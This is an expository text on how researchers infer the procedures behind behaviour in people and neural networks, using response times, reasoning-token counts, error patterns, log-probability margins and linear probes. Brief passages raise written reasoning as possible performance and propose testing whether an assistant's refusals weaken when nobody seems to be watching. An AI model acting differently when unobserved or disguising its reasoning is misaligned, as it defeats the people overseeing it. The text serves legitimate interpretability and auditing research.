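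Townsend argues that a rising straight line mainly shows that capacity is limited. A flat line is much better evidence against serial search, because a serial search could produce one only by speeding up each comparison in proportion to the length of the list. According to *Set size slope still does not distinguish parallel from serial search* (2017), theories of visual search still rely on inferring serial search from a rising line, more than 40 years after the flaws in that inference became known. Sternberg reviewed the evidence in 2016 and concluded that serial exhaustive search was still the best explanation, according to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*.

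Townsend recommends tests that change the difficulty of individual comparisons but not their number. Suppose there are two comparisons, each taking 30 milliseconds if it is easy and 60 if it is hard. In a serial search, making the second one hard always adds 30 milliseconds, taking the total from 60 to 90 if the first is easy and from 90 to 120 if it is hard. In a parallel search with independent comparisons, making the second one hard adds 30 milliseconds if the first is easy but nothing if the first is hard, because the first already takes 60 milliseconds. The test works only if the researcher can change one comparison without affecting the other. It also can't distinguish the serial search from the capacity-sharing search, which has the same total work of 60, 90 or 120 milliseconds.

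### From elapsed time to number of steps

All these arguments assume that a process with more steps takes longer. Buller thinks we can assume this only if a given computational step is the same type of brain process each time. Otherwise, a theory on which problem 2 takes more steps than problem 1 could still be true even if people solve problem 2 faster, because its steps may have run faster on that occasion.

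If everyone is slower on problem 1 each time the experiment is repeated, it is very unlikely that the steps of problem 2 happened to get the faster brain process every time. Buller agrees, but argues that we have reason to expect regular times only if types of step are linked to types of brain process. Even that link is not enough if the two problems involve entirely different steps, since the steps for problem 2 could then be consistently faster. Researchers would also need to know which brain processes are involved and roughly how long each one takes.

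Buller is right that repetition alone can't justify the inference, but he demands more than the inference requires. Sternberg's calculation works if a comparison takes the same time on average whatever the length of the list. Physically different processes could meet that condition if they were about equally fast.

The link between response time and amount of computation is much clearer in an artificial network, because engineers can specify and count the operations the chip performs. However, the count is often the same for every question, which limits its value as evidence.

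### Measuring latency in a network

Most language models have a fixed number of layers and run through all of them once for each token they produce. A model with 60 layers uses all 60 whether the next token answers "What is 2 + 2?" or a hard question in physics. The work per token depends on how much earlier text the model processes, but not on how difficult the question is.

Response time therefore depends mostly on factors such as the chips, how many other users' requests the server is processing in the same batch, and whether it has cached its earlier work on the same prompt. Some servers also let a small model guess several tokens ahead and have the large model check them together. Predictable text then arrives faster, but the speedup depends on how well the small model guesses, which may have little to do with the large model's procedure.

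If a model takes the same time to answer questions about long and short lists, that is much weaker evidence about its algorithm than the same result would be for a person, because the model's design may have guaranteed it.

A network's fixed depth rules out some procedures. The subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm needs 499 subtractions for 1,000 and 2, each starting from the result of the one before. If each subtraction takes at least one layer, a network with 60 layers can't do them all before its first token. If that token is the right answer, the network must be using a different procedure. Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) mention a similar limit for the brain in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*. At a few milliseconds per step, a one-second thought has room for only about a hundred steps in a row.

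One better measure of latency than clock time is the number of reasoning tokens, which a reasoning model writes before it answers. Each token requires another run through the model's layers, so the token count is also the number of extra runs. Writing out the steps to divide 1,000 by 2 would therefore take far more tokens with repeated subtraction than with division.

Another measure is the number of recurrent steps, in networks that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. These include some game-playing networks, which researchers can give extra steps before a move. Butkus and colleagues trained image classifiers with up to six layers and five recurrent steps. The network produces class probabilities at every step and combines them using weights w_t that depend on the image and add up to 1. Its "time used" is

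Σ_t w_t × t,

so an image has a high value if the answer relies mostly on later steps. During training, the researchers added this quantity to the network's error, multiplied by a price, so that relying on later steps was worthwhile only if it improved accuracy enough.

Time used rose when the researchers covered part of an image, although the network had not seen such images in training. It was also higher for images that people took longer to classify, even after the researchers controlled for the difficulty of the image. Both people's response times and the networks' time used were lowest for cars and highest for deer. But the network needs all five steps to work out the weights, so it does the same amount of computation for a car as for a deer, and timing the network would not reveal the difference. The measure shows which steps the answer depends on.

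An auditor who can read a network's activations can also look for the layer at which the answer settles. The usual way is to apply the network's final readout after each layer, as if it were the last, and find the layer from which the top answer no longer changes. One answer might settle at layer 20 and another at layer 50, but all the layers still run, so an outside observer can't see this difference. The method can place the settling layer too late, because earlier layers may hold the answer in a form that the final readout can't decode.

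### Reasoning length and human response times

The number of reasoning tokens is the easiest of these measures to obtain. De Varda and colleagues (2025) compared it with how long people take on the same problems, across seven kinds of task including arithmetic, syllogisms and formal logic. They mainly used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Davidson (2026) reports in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* that the correlations De Varda and colleagues found ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, depending on the task.

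Such correlations may arise because some problems are longer. People need more time to read them, and models may write more about them. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, controlled for length in a study of 120 people and 160 short stories. The task was to pick the more plausible of two explanations for what happened between a story's beginning and its ending. Item length correlated at 0.67 with people's response times. If it also correlated at, say, 0.5 with the number of reasoning tokens, length alone would produce a correlation of 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.33, between tokens and response times.

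Arthur removed the effect of length with a partial correlation. If x is the number of tokens, y the response time and z the length of the item, all on a logarithmic scale, it is

(r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

In the invented example this is zero. For the seven reasoning models that Arthur tested, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, so item length does not explain the whole relationship. Averaging over repeated runs increased it, for instance from 0.41 to 0.55 for one of the smaller models, because the length of the reasoning in a single run is partly random.

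The relationship may depend little on special training in reasoning, though. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model that Arthur asked to think step by step, had a partial correlation of 0.20. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.33, but with 160 items the difference was not statistically significant.

Davidson used a task with no correct answers. From each of 15 pairs of invented social media posts, 1,854 people chose the post that more clearly broke a policy on hate speech. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. The posts were similar in length, and Davidson controlled for the small differences. He made some choices harder by giving both posts the same slur, so that people had to look for other differences. People took 31% longer over these pairs, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more reasoning tokens.

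For individual decisions, however, the correlations between human time and reasoning length were only 0.15 to 0.19, so one explains about 2% to 4% of the variation in the other. The correlations rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged the decisions for each combination of slurs. With about 27,000 decisions across 28 combinations, averaging removed nearly all the noise from individual people, along with any other differences between pairs with the same combination. People and models evidently found the same kinds of comparison hard, but reasoning length is a poor guide to how long a particular person will take over a particular pair.

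### Why similar times don't imply the same procedure

Sternberg's two kinds of serial search show that even a perfect correlation may not identify the algorithm. When the answer is "yes", an exhaustive search of lists of one to six digits makes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 comparisons, while a self-terminating search makes 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 on average. The correlation between the two sets of numbers is exactly 1, because a correlation doesn't measure the slope that distinguishes them.

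Davidson does not claim that people and models reason in the same way, and says that de Varda and colleagues did not aim to show this either. Systems that reason differently can both spend more effort on harder problems. A model might also write more about problems that look hard without needing the extra text, because its training examples paired hard problems with long solutions. Davidson replies that many reasoning models also learn by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, and that his task had no correct answers to learn. But he accepts that the models may have picked up a general habit of writing more about close comparisons.

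Reasoning length may also fail to distinguish procedures within a single model. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave language models a puzzle in which two of several variables determine an outcome through a logical rule. A model can check one pair of variables at a time against all the observations, or go through the observations one at a time and cross off the pairs that don't fit. With 6 variables there are 15 pairs, so for 4 observations either procedure takes at most 60 checks.

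Hu and colleagues used another language model as a judge to identify the strategy from what the models wrote. The judge agreed with human labels on 86% of 100 test examples. The models mostly checked pairs when there were few variables and moved towards crossing variables off as the number grew. Text length grew linearly with the number of variables, with no obvious break where the strategy changed. It also grew more slowly than it would under either strategy if the model wrote out every check, since the number of pairs rises from 3 to 120 as the variables go from 3 to 16. The models were probably skipping steps or taking shortcuts, so text length does not show how many steps they took.

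Length could still help distinguish the two methods on well-chosen puzzles. If the rule is that both variables must be on, a single observation can eliminate many pairs, so crossing off should finish much sooner than checking pairs one by one. An auditor could look for that difference, much as Jekel and colleagues looked for tasks on which strategies predict different decision times.

### Work without visible reasoning

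Reasoning length measures a model's computation only if the model writes that computation out. Davidson notes the objection that written reasoning can be partly a performance, with tokens that don't reflect what the network computes. A model might also do more of the computation within its layers and write less. If it could control what it writes, it could make its reasoning longer or shorter regardless of what the problem required.

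The words in a model's written reasoning may not matter much. Arthur cites experiments in which meaningless filler tokens worked as well as written reasoning on some tasks, presumably because each token gives the network another run through its layers. He also cites models that pass their internal activations from step to step without producing any text. An auditor can count the runs when a model uses filler tokens, though the text reveals nothing else, and may have nothing to count from outside when the model produces no text.

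A short answer is therefore not good evidence of a simple procedure. If the assistant refuses at once to delete a company's backup files, with no written reasoning, it may be following a fixed habit. But a capable model might also compare the consequences of deleting and refusing within its layers before producing the first token, and the count of reasoning tokens would be zero in both cases.

An auditor can learn more by limiting a model's written reasoning than by measuring it. When Hu and colleagues made a model answer their puzzles without written reasoning, its accuracy fell rapidly towards chance as the number of variables grew. The written steps, or at least the extra computation they allowed, were therefore necessary on those puzzles. If a model does as well without them, it can do the necessary work inside its layers, and the auditor has to look there to find out how.

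## Error types and difficulty profiles as evidence

Response time and reasoning length indicate, at best, how much work a question took. A wrong answer can also show which step went wrong.

Suppose two children take the same test of two-digit subtraction, and both fail exactly the questions that require borrowing. They have the same error rate and the same difficulty profile, meaning their accuracy on each kind of question. But on 62 − 44, where the right answer is 18, one child writes 22 and the other 28. The first takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so 4 − 2 = 2 and 6 − 4 = 2. The second turns the 2 into 12, so 12 − 4 = 8, but doesn't reduce the 6 to 5, so the left column is still 6 − 4 = 2.

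Brown and VanLehn's *Repair Theory* (1980) includes both rules in its long list of faulty subtraction procedures, or bugs. Their group had used computer programs to analyse the tests of thousands of pupils. Diagnosing a child with a particular bug predicts the digits of the wrong answers as well as which questions the child will fail. Some questions don't distinguish the two bugs. On 61 − 26 both children write 45, because one works out 6 − 1 and the other 11 − 6, and both get 5.

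Telling closely related bugs apart takes more carefully chosen questions. On 306 − 187, some children change the 0 to a 9 when they borrow but leave the 3 alone, which gives 219 instead of 119. Others make this mistake only when the digit to the left of the 0 has another digit underneath it, and they also write 219. On 103 − 45 there is nothing underneath the 1, so the first group writes 158 and the second writes 58, a correct answer that can still help to diagnose their faulty rule.

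Brown and VanLehn also tried to explain why children have these bugs and not others. In their theory, a child who is missing a step gets stuck and improvises. For example, a child who has not learned to borrow gets stuck at 2 − 4, and may swap the digits, write 0 or abandon the question. These three different-looking mistakes have the same cause. The theory also limits which faulty rules to consider. Without such a limit, someone could explain any set of wrong answers by inventing a rule to fit them.

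Many children's mistakes did not fit a known bug. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that diagnostic programs of this kind failed for about half of the children they analysed. Some of those children may have made careless slips or switched between rules, as Siegler's pupils did when adding.

### When rival procedures make no errors

Errors may not always distinguish two procedures that give the same correct answers. To subtract 44 from 62, a child can borrow, turning the 2 into 12 and taking one from the 6. A child can also turn the 2 into 12 and add one to the tens digit of 44 instead. Done correctly, both methods always give the same answer, so correct answers cannot show which method a child used. A mistake may not show it either, since a child who forgets to adjust the tens column writes 28 with either method.

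Harder or longer questions may exceed one procedure's limits before the other's, as 1,000 and 2 did with Euclid's subtraction method. But the system may switch procedures when questions get harder, and then those errors are not evidence of how it answers the easy ones.

Another option is to add noise. If each step goes wrong with probability p, and nothing corrects the mistake, a procedure with n steps succeeds with probability

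(1 − p)^n.

If each step has a 1% chance of error, the subtraction method finds the greatest common divisor of 1,000 and 2 correctly only 0.7% of the time, because it needs 499 steps. The division method needs one step and is right 99% of the time. For 13 and 8, both methods need five steps and are right 95% of the time.

Psychologists also infer how people store information from the errors they make when their memory is overloaded. Dawson's *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* describes how people who briefly hold a list of words in mind confuse words that sound alike, even if they read the words and never heard them. This suggests that they store the words as sounds.

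Researchers can add random noise to a neural network's activations or corrupt its prompt. However, most language models run all their layers for every token, so noise in each layer doesn't necessarily affect a longer procedure more often. The formula fits better when the model writes out its steps.

The third option is to measure how strongly the model prefers its answer. A model that always picks the right answer may give it a higher probability on some questions than on others, and rival algorithms may produce different patterns. Researchers have used logits in this way to compare networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. An auditor could do the same with the assistant that always refuses to delete backup files. If its probability of refusing drops whenever the prompt suggests that nobody is watching, that is evidence against a fixed habit.

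### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) studied how seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families compare lengths and masses in metric units, imperial units and mixtures of the two.

The correct answer depends on the sign of

M = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units, and the logarithms are to base 10. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, M is about −0.04. It is negative, so 1.2 m is longer, and it is close to zero, so the comparison is close.

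A model could get the right answer by converting each quantity to a common unit first:

(log r₁ + log s₁) − (log r₂ + log s₂).

Or it could compare the numbers, compare the units and add the results:

(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂).

These procedures always give the same answer. A third possibility is that the model weighs rough cues against each other, such as "the first number is larger" and "the second unit is larger". It would be right when the cues agree but could be wrong when they conflict.

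Accuracy was close to 100% when one quantity was at least ten times the other, and fell to between 75% and 79% when they were within a factor of about 1.6. This difficulty profile does not establish which algorithm the model runs, because a model that converted units imprecisely would also make more errors on close comparisons.

Sasaki and colleagues therefore used the log-probability margin, the average log-probability per token of one answer minus that of the other. They fitted simple linear models to 20,000 comparisons to predict this margin from different sets of quantities, then tested the models on 5,000 new comparisons. The table shows how much of the variance in the margin each set explained for metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about four billion parameters. "Close pairs" are those with M between −0.2 and 0.2.

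| Quantities used for the prediction | All pairs | Close pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True size difference, M | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| The two quantities in a common unit | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| Exact number difference and unit difference | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Only the signs of those two differences | 81.7% | 76.3% |
| All the rough cues together | 88.6% | 68.7% |

The signs predict the model's preferences so well on close pairs partly because they contain information that the true size difference, M, lacks. Different metric units of length differ by at least a factor of ten, so if two quantities in different units are nearly equal, the larger number must go with the smaller unit, and the cues conflict. A model that weighs the cues should have a weaker preference here than when the units are the same and only the numbers matter. M is tiny in both cases, so it cannot predict this change in preference.

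But a model that converted units imprecisely might also be less confident when the units differ, since it needs no conversion when they are the same. So the 76% is good evidence that the model treats numbers and units separately in some way, but weaker evidence that it never works out the actual lengths.

The contrast between 2% and 76% also depends on the kind of fit. When Sasaki and colleagues replaced the linear models with small neural networks, the true size difference explained 36% of the variance on close pairs, and the number and unit differences explained 74%. The separate differences still have a large advantage, but it is much smaller than in the table.

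The signs did similarly well on close pairs in three of the other four unit settings, but when metric and imperial lengths were mixed, their predictions were slightly worse than guessing the average margin. One likely reason is that the sign is the same for a yard and a metre, which are almost the same length, as for a millimetre and a kilometre. Cues that also reflected roughly how large the differences were explained 30%.

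### Changing the number and unit differences

Sasaki and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these differences. They used a method called distributed alignment search to find one part of the activations that carries the number difference and another that carries the unit difference. They then replaced each part with the corresponding part from a different question.

For example, the number difference might come from a question that compares 500 with 2, which makes it log 250, or about 2.4. The unit difference might come from a question that compares centimetres with metres, which makes it −2. The sum is positive, so the model should now choose the first quantity, whatever the original question was.

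On matched examples, averaged over three layers, the model's answer changed or stayed the same as predicted 89.1% of the time. The figure was 80.8% when the researchers looked for the two converted quantities instead, and 77.7% when they looked for the two numbers and two units as four separate quantities. Chance was 50%, and replacing randomly chosen parts of the activations did no better.

These results favour comparing numbers and units separately over converting each quantity first. They don't show that the model uses rough cues, because the prediction comes from adding the exact differences, which gives the right answer for every pair. The evidence for rough cues comes from the log-probability margins. The 80.8% also suggests that the activations carry some information about the converted quantities.

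Sasaki and colleagues state that their analyses do not identify a unique mechanism or rule out exact computation, and that a model might use both exact computation and shortcuts. Their main experiments covered only immediate answers. When they let a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B write out its work, it often converted the units explicitly, for instance turning 4.597 cm into 45.97 mm before comparing it with 46.431 mm.

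### The same effect with different errors

Psychologists often describe behaviour by the direction of an effect, such as lower accuracy when a task includes a distraction. If a language model shows the same effect as people, that is weak evidence that it works like a person. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open-weight models with published human data on text versions of 13 psychological tasks.

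In one task, the model receives a series of letters and must report whether the latest one matches the letter two places back. Some letters are lures, which match a recent letter but not the one two places back. People and models appear to make the same kind of mistake, since both wrongly report a match more often for lures than for other non-matching letters, but their error rates are very different. Models reported a match for 33% of the ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. Models also hardly distinguished real matches from lures, as the rates at which they reported a match for the two differed by only 5 percentage points, compared with 37 for people.

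The Stroop task gives a similar result. A person names the colour in which a word appears, and the word may name a different colour. The models' version gave the colour in a text label. When the word and the colour conflicted, accuracy fell from 98% to 93% for people and from 93% to 56% for the models. The models often answered with the word, which suggests that they were using the wrong part of the prompt.

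Some of these differences may come from the tasks rather than the procedures. No people took the text versions, and the models could look back at earlier letters, which people have to remember. Model size also mattered for some tasks. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the extra interference in the Stroop task was small and might have been due to chance, but false matches in the letter task were no less common. Hou and colleagues did not test any closed models, so the strongest current systems might behave differently.

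Their results also depended on how they measured confidence. They calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. The figure was 71% for people's stated confidence and 57% for the models'. For the probabilities that models assigned to their answers, it was 76% in the 41 models with enough data. An auditor who can read token probabilities should therefore use them rather than ask the model how sure it is.

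Bets were even less informative. In a task where the models could bet one or two sweets on each answer, 37 of the 54 always bet the same amount. One of them, Gemma3 27B, was right 87% of the time but always made the low bet. When Hou and colleagues labelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, so they seemed to prefer a label rather than an amount.

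### Inferring programs from mistakes

Brown's group had to build its list of subtraction bugs largely by hand. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, used language models to search for faulty rules automatically. They studied ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

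The method starts with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. The researchers give a language model this program and somebody's wrong answer, and the model suggests changes to at most eight lines that might produce that answer. Each changed program is a possible explanation of the error, and the researchers keep it only if running it reproduces the wrong answer, with up to two mismatched cells allowed in grids of ten or more.

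In one puzzle, the correct rule colours the least common shape red and all the others blue. People's most common mistake fits a different rule, which colours the rightmost shape red. That rule works for the first two examples but fails on the third, so people may have settled on it before checking all the examples.

The method found at least one matching program for 49% of people's mistakes and for 51% to 63% of those made by two reasoning models, one of them tested at three levels of reasoning effort. The faulty programs were usually simpler than the correct ones. For people, they were 19% shorter on one set of puzzles, compared with 5% when the researchers used the same method to reproduce correct answers. Lower effort led to simpler faulty programs in GPT-OSS-120B, which were 19% shorter than the comparison programs at high effort and 29% shorter at low effort. But the method can only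 replace or remove lines, so it probably misses mistakes that come from overcomplicated rules.

A program that reproduces a mistake may not be the one the person or model used. LeGris and colleagues tested their method on 148 mistakes that they had created with known programs. When the method could change up to three lines, it found a matching program for all but one mistake but recovered the original program in only about two-thirds of cases. People's mistakes typically had two matching programs each. More puzzles could help, just as 103 − 45 separates subtraction bugs that agree on 306 − 187. An auditor could run the two matching programs on new grids until their answers differ, then give the model that puzzle.

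People and models made broadly similar kinds of mistakes but tended to fail on different puzzles. Across puzzles, people's success rates correlated with the models' at only 0.30 to 0.34, whereas the models' success rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Either finding alone would misrepresent how similar people and models are.

### Other reasons why questions are hard

A difficulty profile can reflect how common an answer is in the training data rather than how many steps it takes to reach. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The steps are the same for any message, but GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the decoded text was a probable sentence and 13% when it was improbable. In 2024 they found the same tendency in o1, an early reasoning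 model from OpenAI, although it was much more accurate overall.

How often a task appears in training data can also provide evidence about the procedure a model uses. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested models on shift ciphers and varied how far the letters moved. A model that has memorised common examples should do unusually well with a shift of 13, which is popular online. A model that counts through the alphabet and sometimes makes mistakes should do worse as the shift gets larger. They found signs of both, and also found that accuracy depended on how probable the answer was. These models are several generations old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones, but an auditor still needs to check for all three patterns.

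Tokenisation, how a model's text is split into tokens, can also cause difficulty. If digits are grouped in threes, a four-digit number needs two tokens and a three-digit number needs one. A sudden drop in accuracy at four digits might then not come from the steps of the calculation. Sasaki and colleagues could largely rule this out because Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models showed the same pattern, although Qwen3 mostly splits numbers into single digits and Olmo 3 mostly uses groups of three. Cues based on the first digit and the number of digits also predicted the margins on close pairs poorly.

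Even after an auditor has controlled for frequency and tokenisation, the same questions may be hard for different procedures. For example, 110 cm and 1.2 m are difficult to compare using either imprecise conversion or rough cues. To separate the two procedures, the auditor could compare 1.2 m with every whole number of centimetres from 101 to 149. The centimetre values all have three digits, and the larger number always goes with the smaller unit. A model that uses only which number is larger and which unit is larger should therefore have roughly the same preference throughout. A model that converts imprecisely should gradually shift from preferring 1.2 m to preferring the other length, with the shift centred near 120 cm.

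## Probing internal activations

The two machines described earlier both report whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, so their outputs match on every string of 0s and 1s. Only the second stores the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by four. If a neural network has learned the same task, an auditor can record its activations and check whether they contain this remainder.

### A probing study, step by step

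The auditor first picks a quantity that only one of the rival procedures computes. Here it can be whether the remainder is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), which only the second machine stores. The auditor then runs the network on several thousand random strings, records its activations at the end of each string, and labels each record "low" or "high".

The usual probe is a linear classifier. It multiplies each activation in the list h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

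p(low) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Training adjusts only the probe's weights w and constant b, not the network. The auditor then tests the probe on new strings.

Suppose the network has two activations and moves a point a quarter of the way round a circle at every 1. Remainders of 0, 1, 2 and 3 then give activations of (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), plus a little noise. A probe with weights (2, 2) and b = 0 separates low remainders (0 and 1) from high ones (2 and 3). After nine 1s the remainder is 1, and the activations might be (0.1, 0.9). The total is 2 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2, so the probe gives "low" a probability of 88%. After fourteen 1s the remainder is 2, and activations of (−0.9, 0.2) give a total of −1.4 and a probability of 20%. The probe is right both times. If the network stored only whether the number of 1s was even or odd, four 1s and six 1s would leave the same activations,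 and no probe could separate low from high better than by guessing.

The auditor trains a separate probe on each layer. If accuracy is at chance up to layer 10 and close to 100% from layer 14, the layers in between probably compute the quantity or rearrange it into a form that a linear probe can read.

Language models also have separate activations for each token, so a probe can show when a quantity appears. In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model solving multi-step arithmetic computes the answer before or while writing out its reasoning. The written text could be the same either way, but a probe should find the answer at the end of the question only if the model computed it before writing. They found that the models had not derived the answer by then and that they computed intermediate answers as they wrote.

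The first difference in Euclid's algorithm is a poor quantity to probe for, because a linear probe with weights of 1 and −1 can recover it from any layer that stores the two input numbers as separate activations, whether or not the model computes it. The low-or-high remainder is a better choice, because no weighted sum of the digits separates low from high for strings of four or more digits.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

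A probe with enough weights can memorise a great deal, and one with hidden layers of its own can also do some of the computation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. Their probes labelled every word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo's training had nothing to do with these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The selectivity of a probe is

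accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units could have learned almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

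Accuracy alone can also point to the wrong layer. A linear probe for part of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify the word itself more easily from the first layer, and the word often indicates its part of speech.

In the counting example, the auditor could give each possible number of 1s a random label. Suppose a flexible probe reaches 98% accuracy on low versus high and 95% on the random labels, so its selectivity is only 3 points. The network may then be storing the full count, with the probe working out both sets of labels from it. This result would be a sign of a third procedure instead of the one the auditor was looking for.

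Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is an unnatural exercise in memorisation, because it gives "love" only one label, although the word can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompts scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real labels. This made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how compactly the probe can describe the labels using the activations, so a probe that has to memorise a lot scores badly even if it is accurate.

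Each control task tests for a particular shortcut, so auditors need one that suits their own experiment. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied internal states from a model's written reasoning into a run without that reasoning, and trained probes to predict which states would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by recognising a state's position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes at the layers they focused on beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

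### What a positive result supports

If a probe passes suitable controls, the auditor can conclude that the layer holds the quantity in an easily readable form, and can rule out any procedure that would have discarded it. For example, if the remainder can be read from a network's activations, the network can't be storing only "even" or "odd".

A probe can find a quantity that the network doesn't use. The network might work out "even" or "odd" with one group of activations and keep the remainder in another group that never affects the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, mention information left over from earlier processing as one such case. They recommend probes mainly for generating hypotheses, which researchers then test by changing the activations. For some purposes, such as warning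 of dangerous behaviour, a reliable probe is useful whether or not the network uses the information the probe reads.

### What a negative result supports

A linear probe can fail even when the activations contain the answer. In the circle network, even remainders are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and odd ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates these two pairs, so a linear probe for "even or odd" gets at most three of the four positions right, although the network needs only one more non-linear step to output the answer. A probe that squares the activations first gets all four right, because h₁² − h₂² is 1 for even remainders and −1 for odd ones. More flexible probes can detect encodings like this, but they are also more likely to compute the quantity themselves.

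A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe, with this much training data, cannot read the quantity from this layer. The auditor can strengthen the result by trying the same probe on a network known to compute the quantity, such as one trained to output the remainder. If the probe succeeds there, but both it and more flexible probes fail at every layer of the original network, the original network is unlikely to compute the remainder. The strongest negative result comes from comparing activations directly, without a probe. If inputs with four 1s and six 1s always produce exactly the same activations throughout the network, it has not kept the remainder.

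### The same function with different representations

It would save a lot of work if an auditor could study one network thoroughly and apply the results to others that behave identically. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show why this can fail. They analyse networks with two layers and no non-linear steps,

y = W₂W₁x,

where x is the input, y is the output and h = W₁x is the list of hidden activations. Take any invertible matrix Q, and replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output stays the same because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, but the hidden activations change from h to Qh.

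Suppose a network's hidden activations are (3, 1) and its output is their sum, 4. Doubling the first activation and halving the second gives (6, 0.5). If the output weights change from (1, 1) to (0.5, 2), the output is still 3 + 1 = 4. But a probe from the original network that reads the difference between the two activations, 3 − 1 = 2, would return 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 on the rescaled network.

Braun and colleagues randomly varied a network's weights among settings that all solve its task. A decoder trained on the initial hidden activations soon failed, although the network's output never changed. They could also choose weights that arranged the hidden activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant. In a non-linear network that classifies handwritten digits, they rearranged the activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing any of the network's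 predicted labels on the training set.

These changes don't necessarily mean that the network runs a different algorithm. Multiplying by Q loses no information, so an auditor who retrains a linear probe can recover its old accuracy. A probe trained on one network can mislead if it is used on another without retraining. But some of the solutions Braun and colleagues describe also pass irrelevant information about the input into the hidden layer, and the output weights then cancel its effect. A retrained probe could find that information even though it has no influence on the output.

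*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that seem to differ more deeply. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, and running it on every pixel draws a skull. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. The researchers then used gradient descent, the standard training method, to train a second network with the same architecture to copy the picture, and the two skulls look the same.

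The only inputs are pixel positions, so Kumar and colleagues could draw each unit's activation across the whole picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, the activations form a disorderly patchwork, and the left and right halves match only in the final layer. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network can alter the mouth's height or make the skull wink, while in the copy it distorts the picture.

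Kumar and colleagues think it unlikely that the copy, like the linear networks, contains the same orderly features in disguise, because many of its units show fine patterns that look nothing like a skull. They also ran a test that does not depend on how the activations are described, shifting the weights in random directions. The Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the copy did not. However, the evidence comes from a few pictures drawn by small networks, so it shows that such differences are possible but not how common they are in language models.

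Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation fractured, because it stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because those pieces interfere with one another. They suspect that large models have the same problem. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but each time gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This is weak evidence for separate adding procedures, but an auditor could check for them by training a probe for the running total on questions about stationery and testing it on questions about animals. A random set of held-out questions would contain both kinds and could hide a difference between them.

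### Whether trained networks converge

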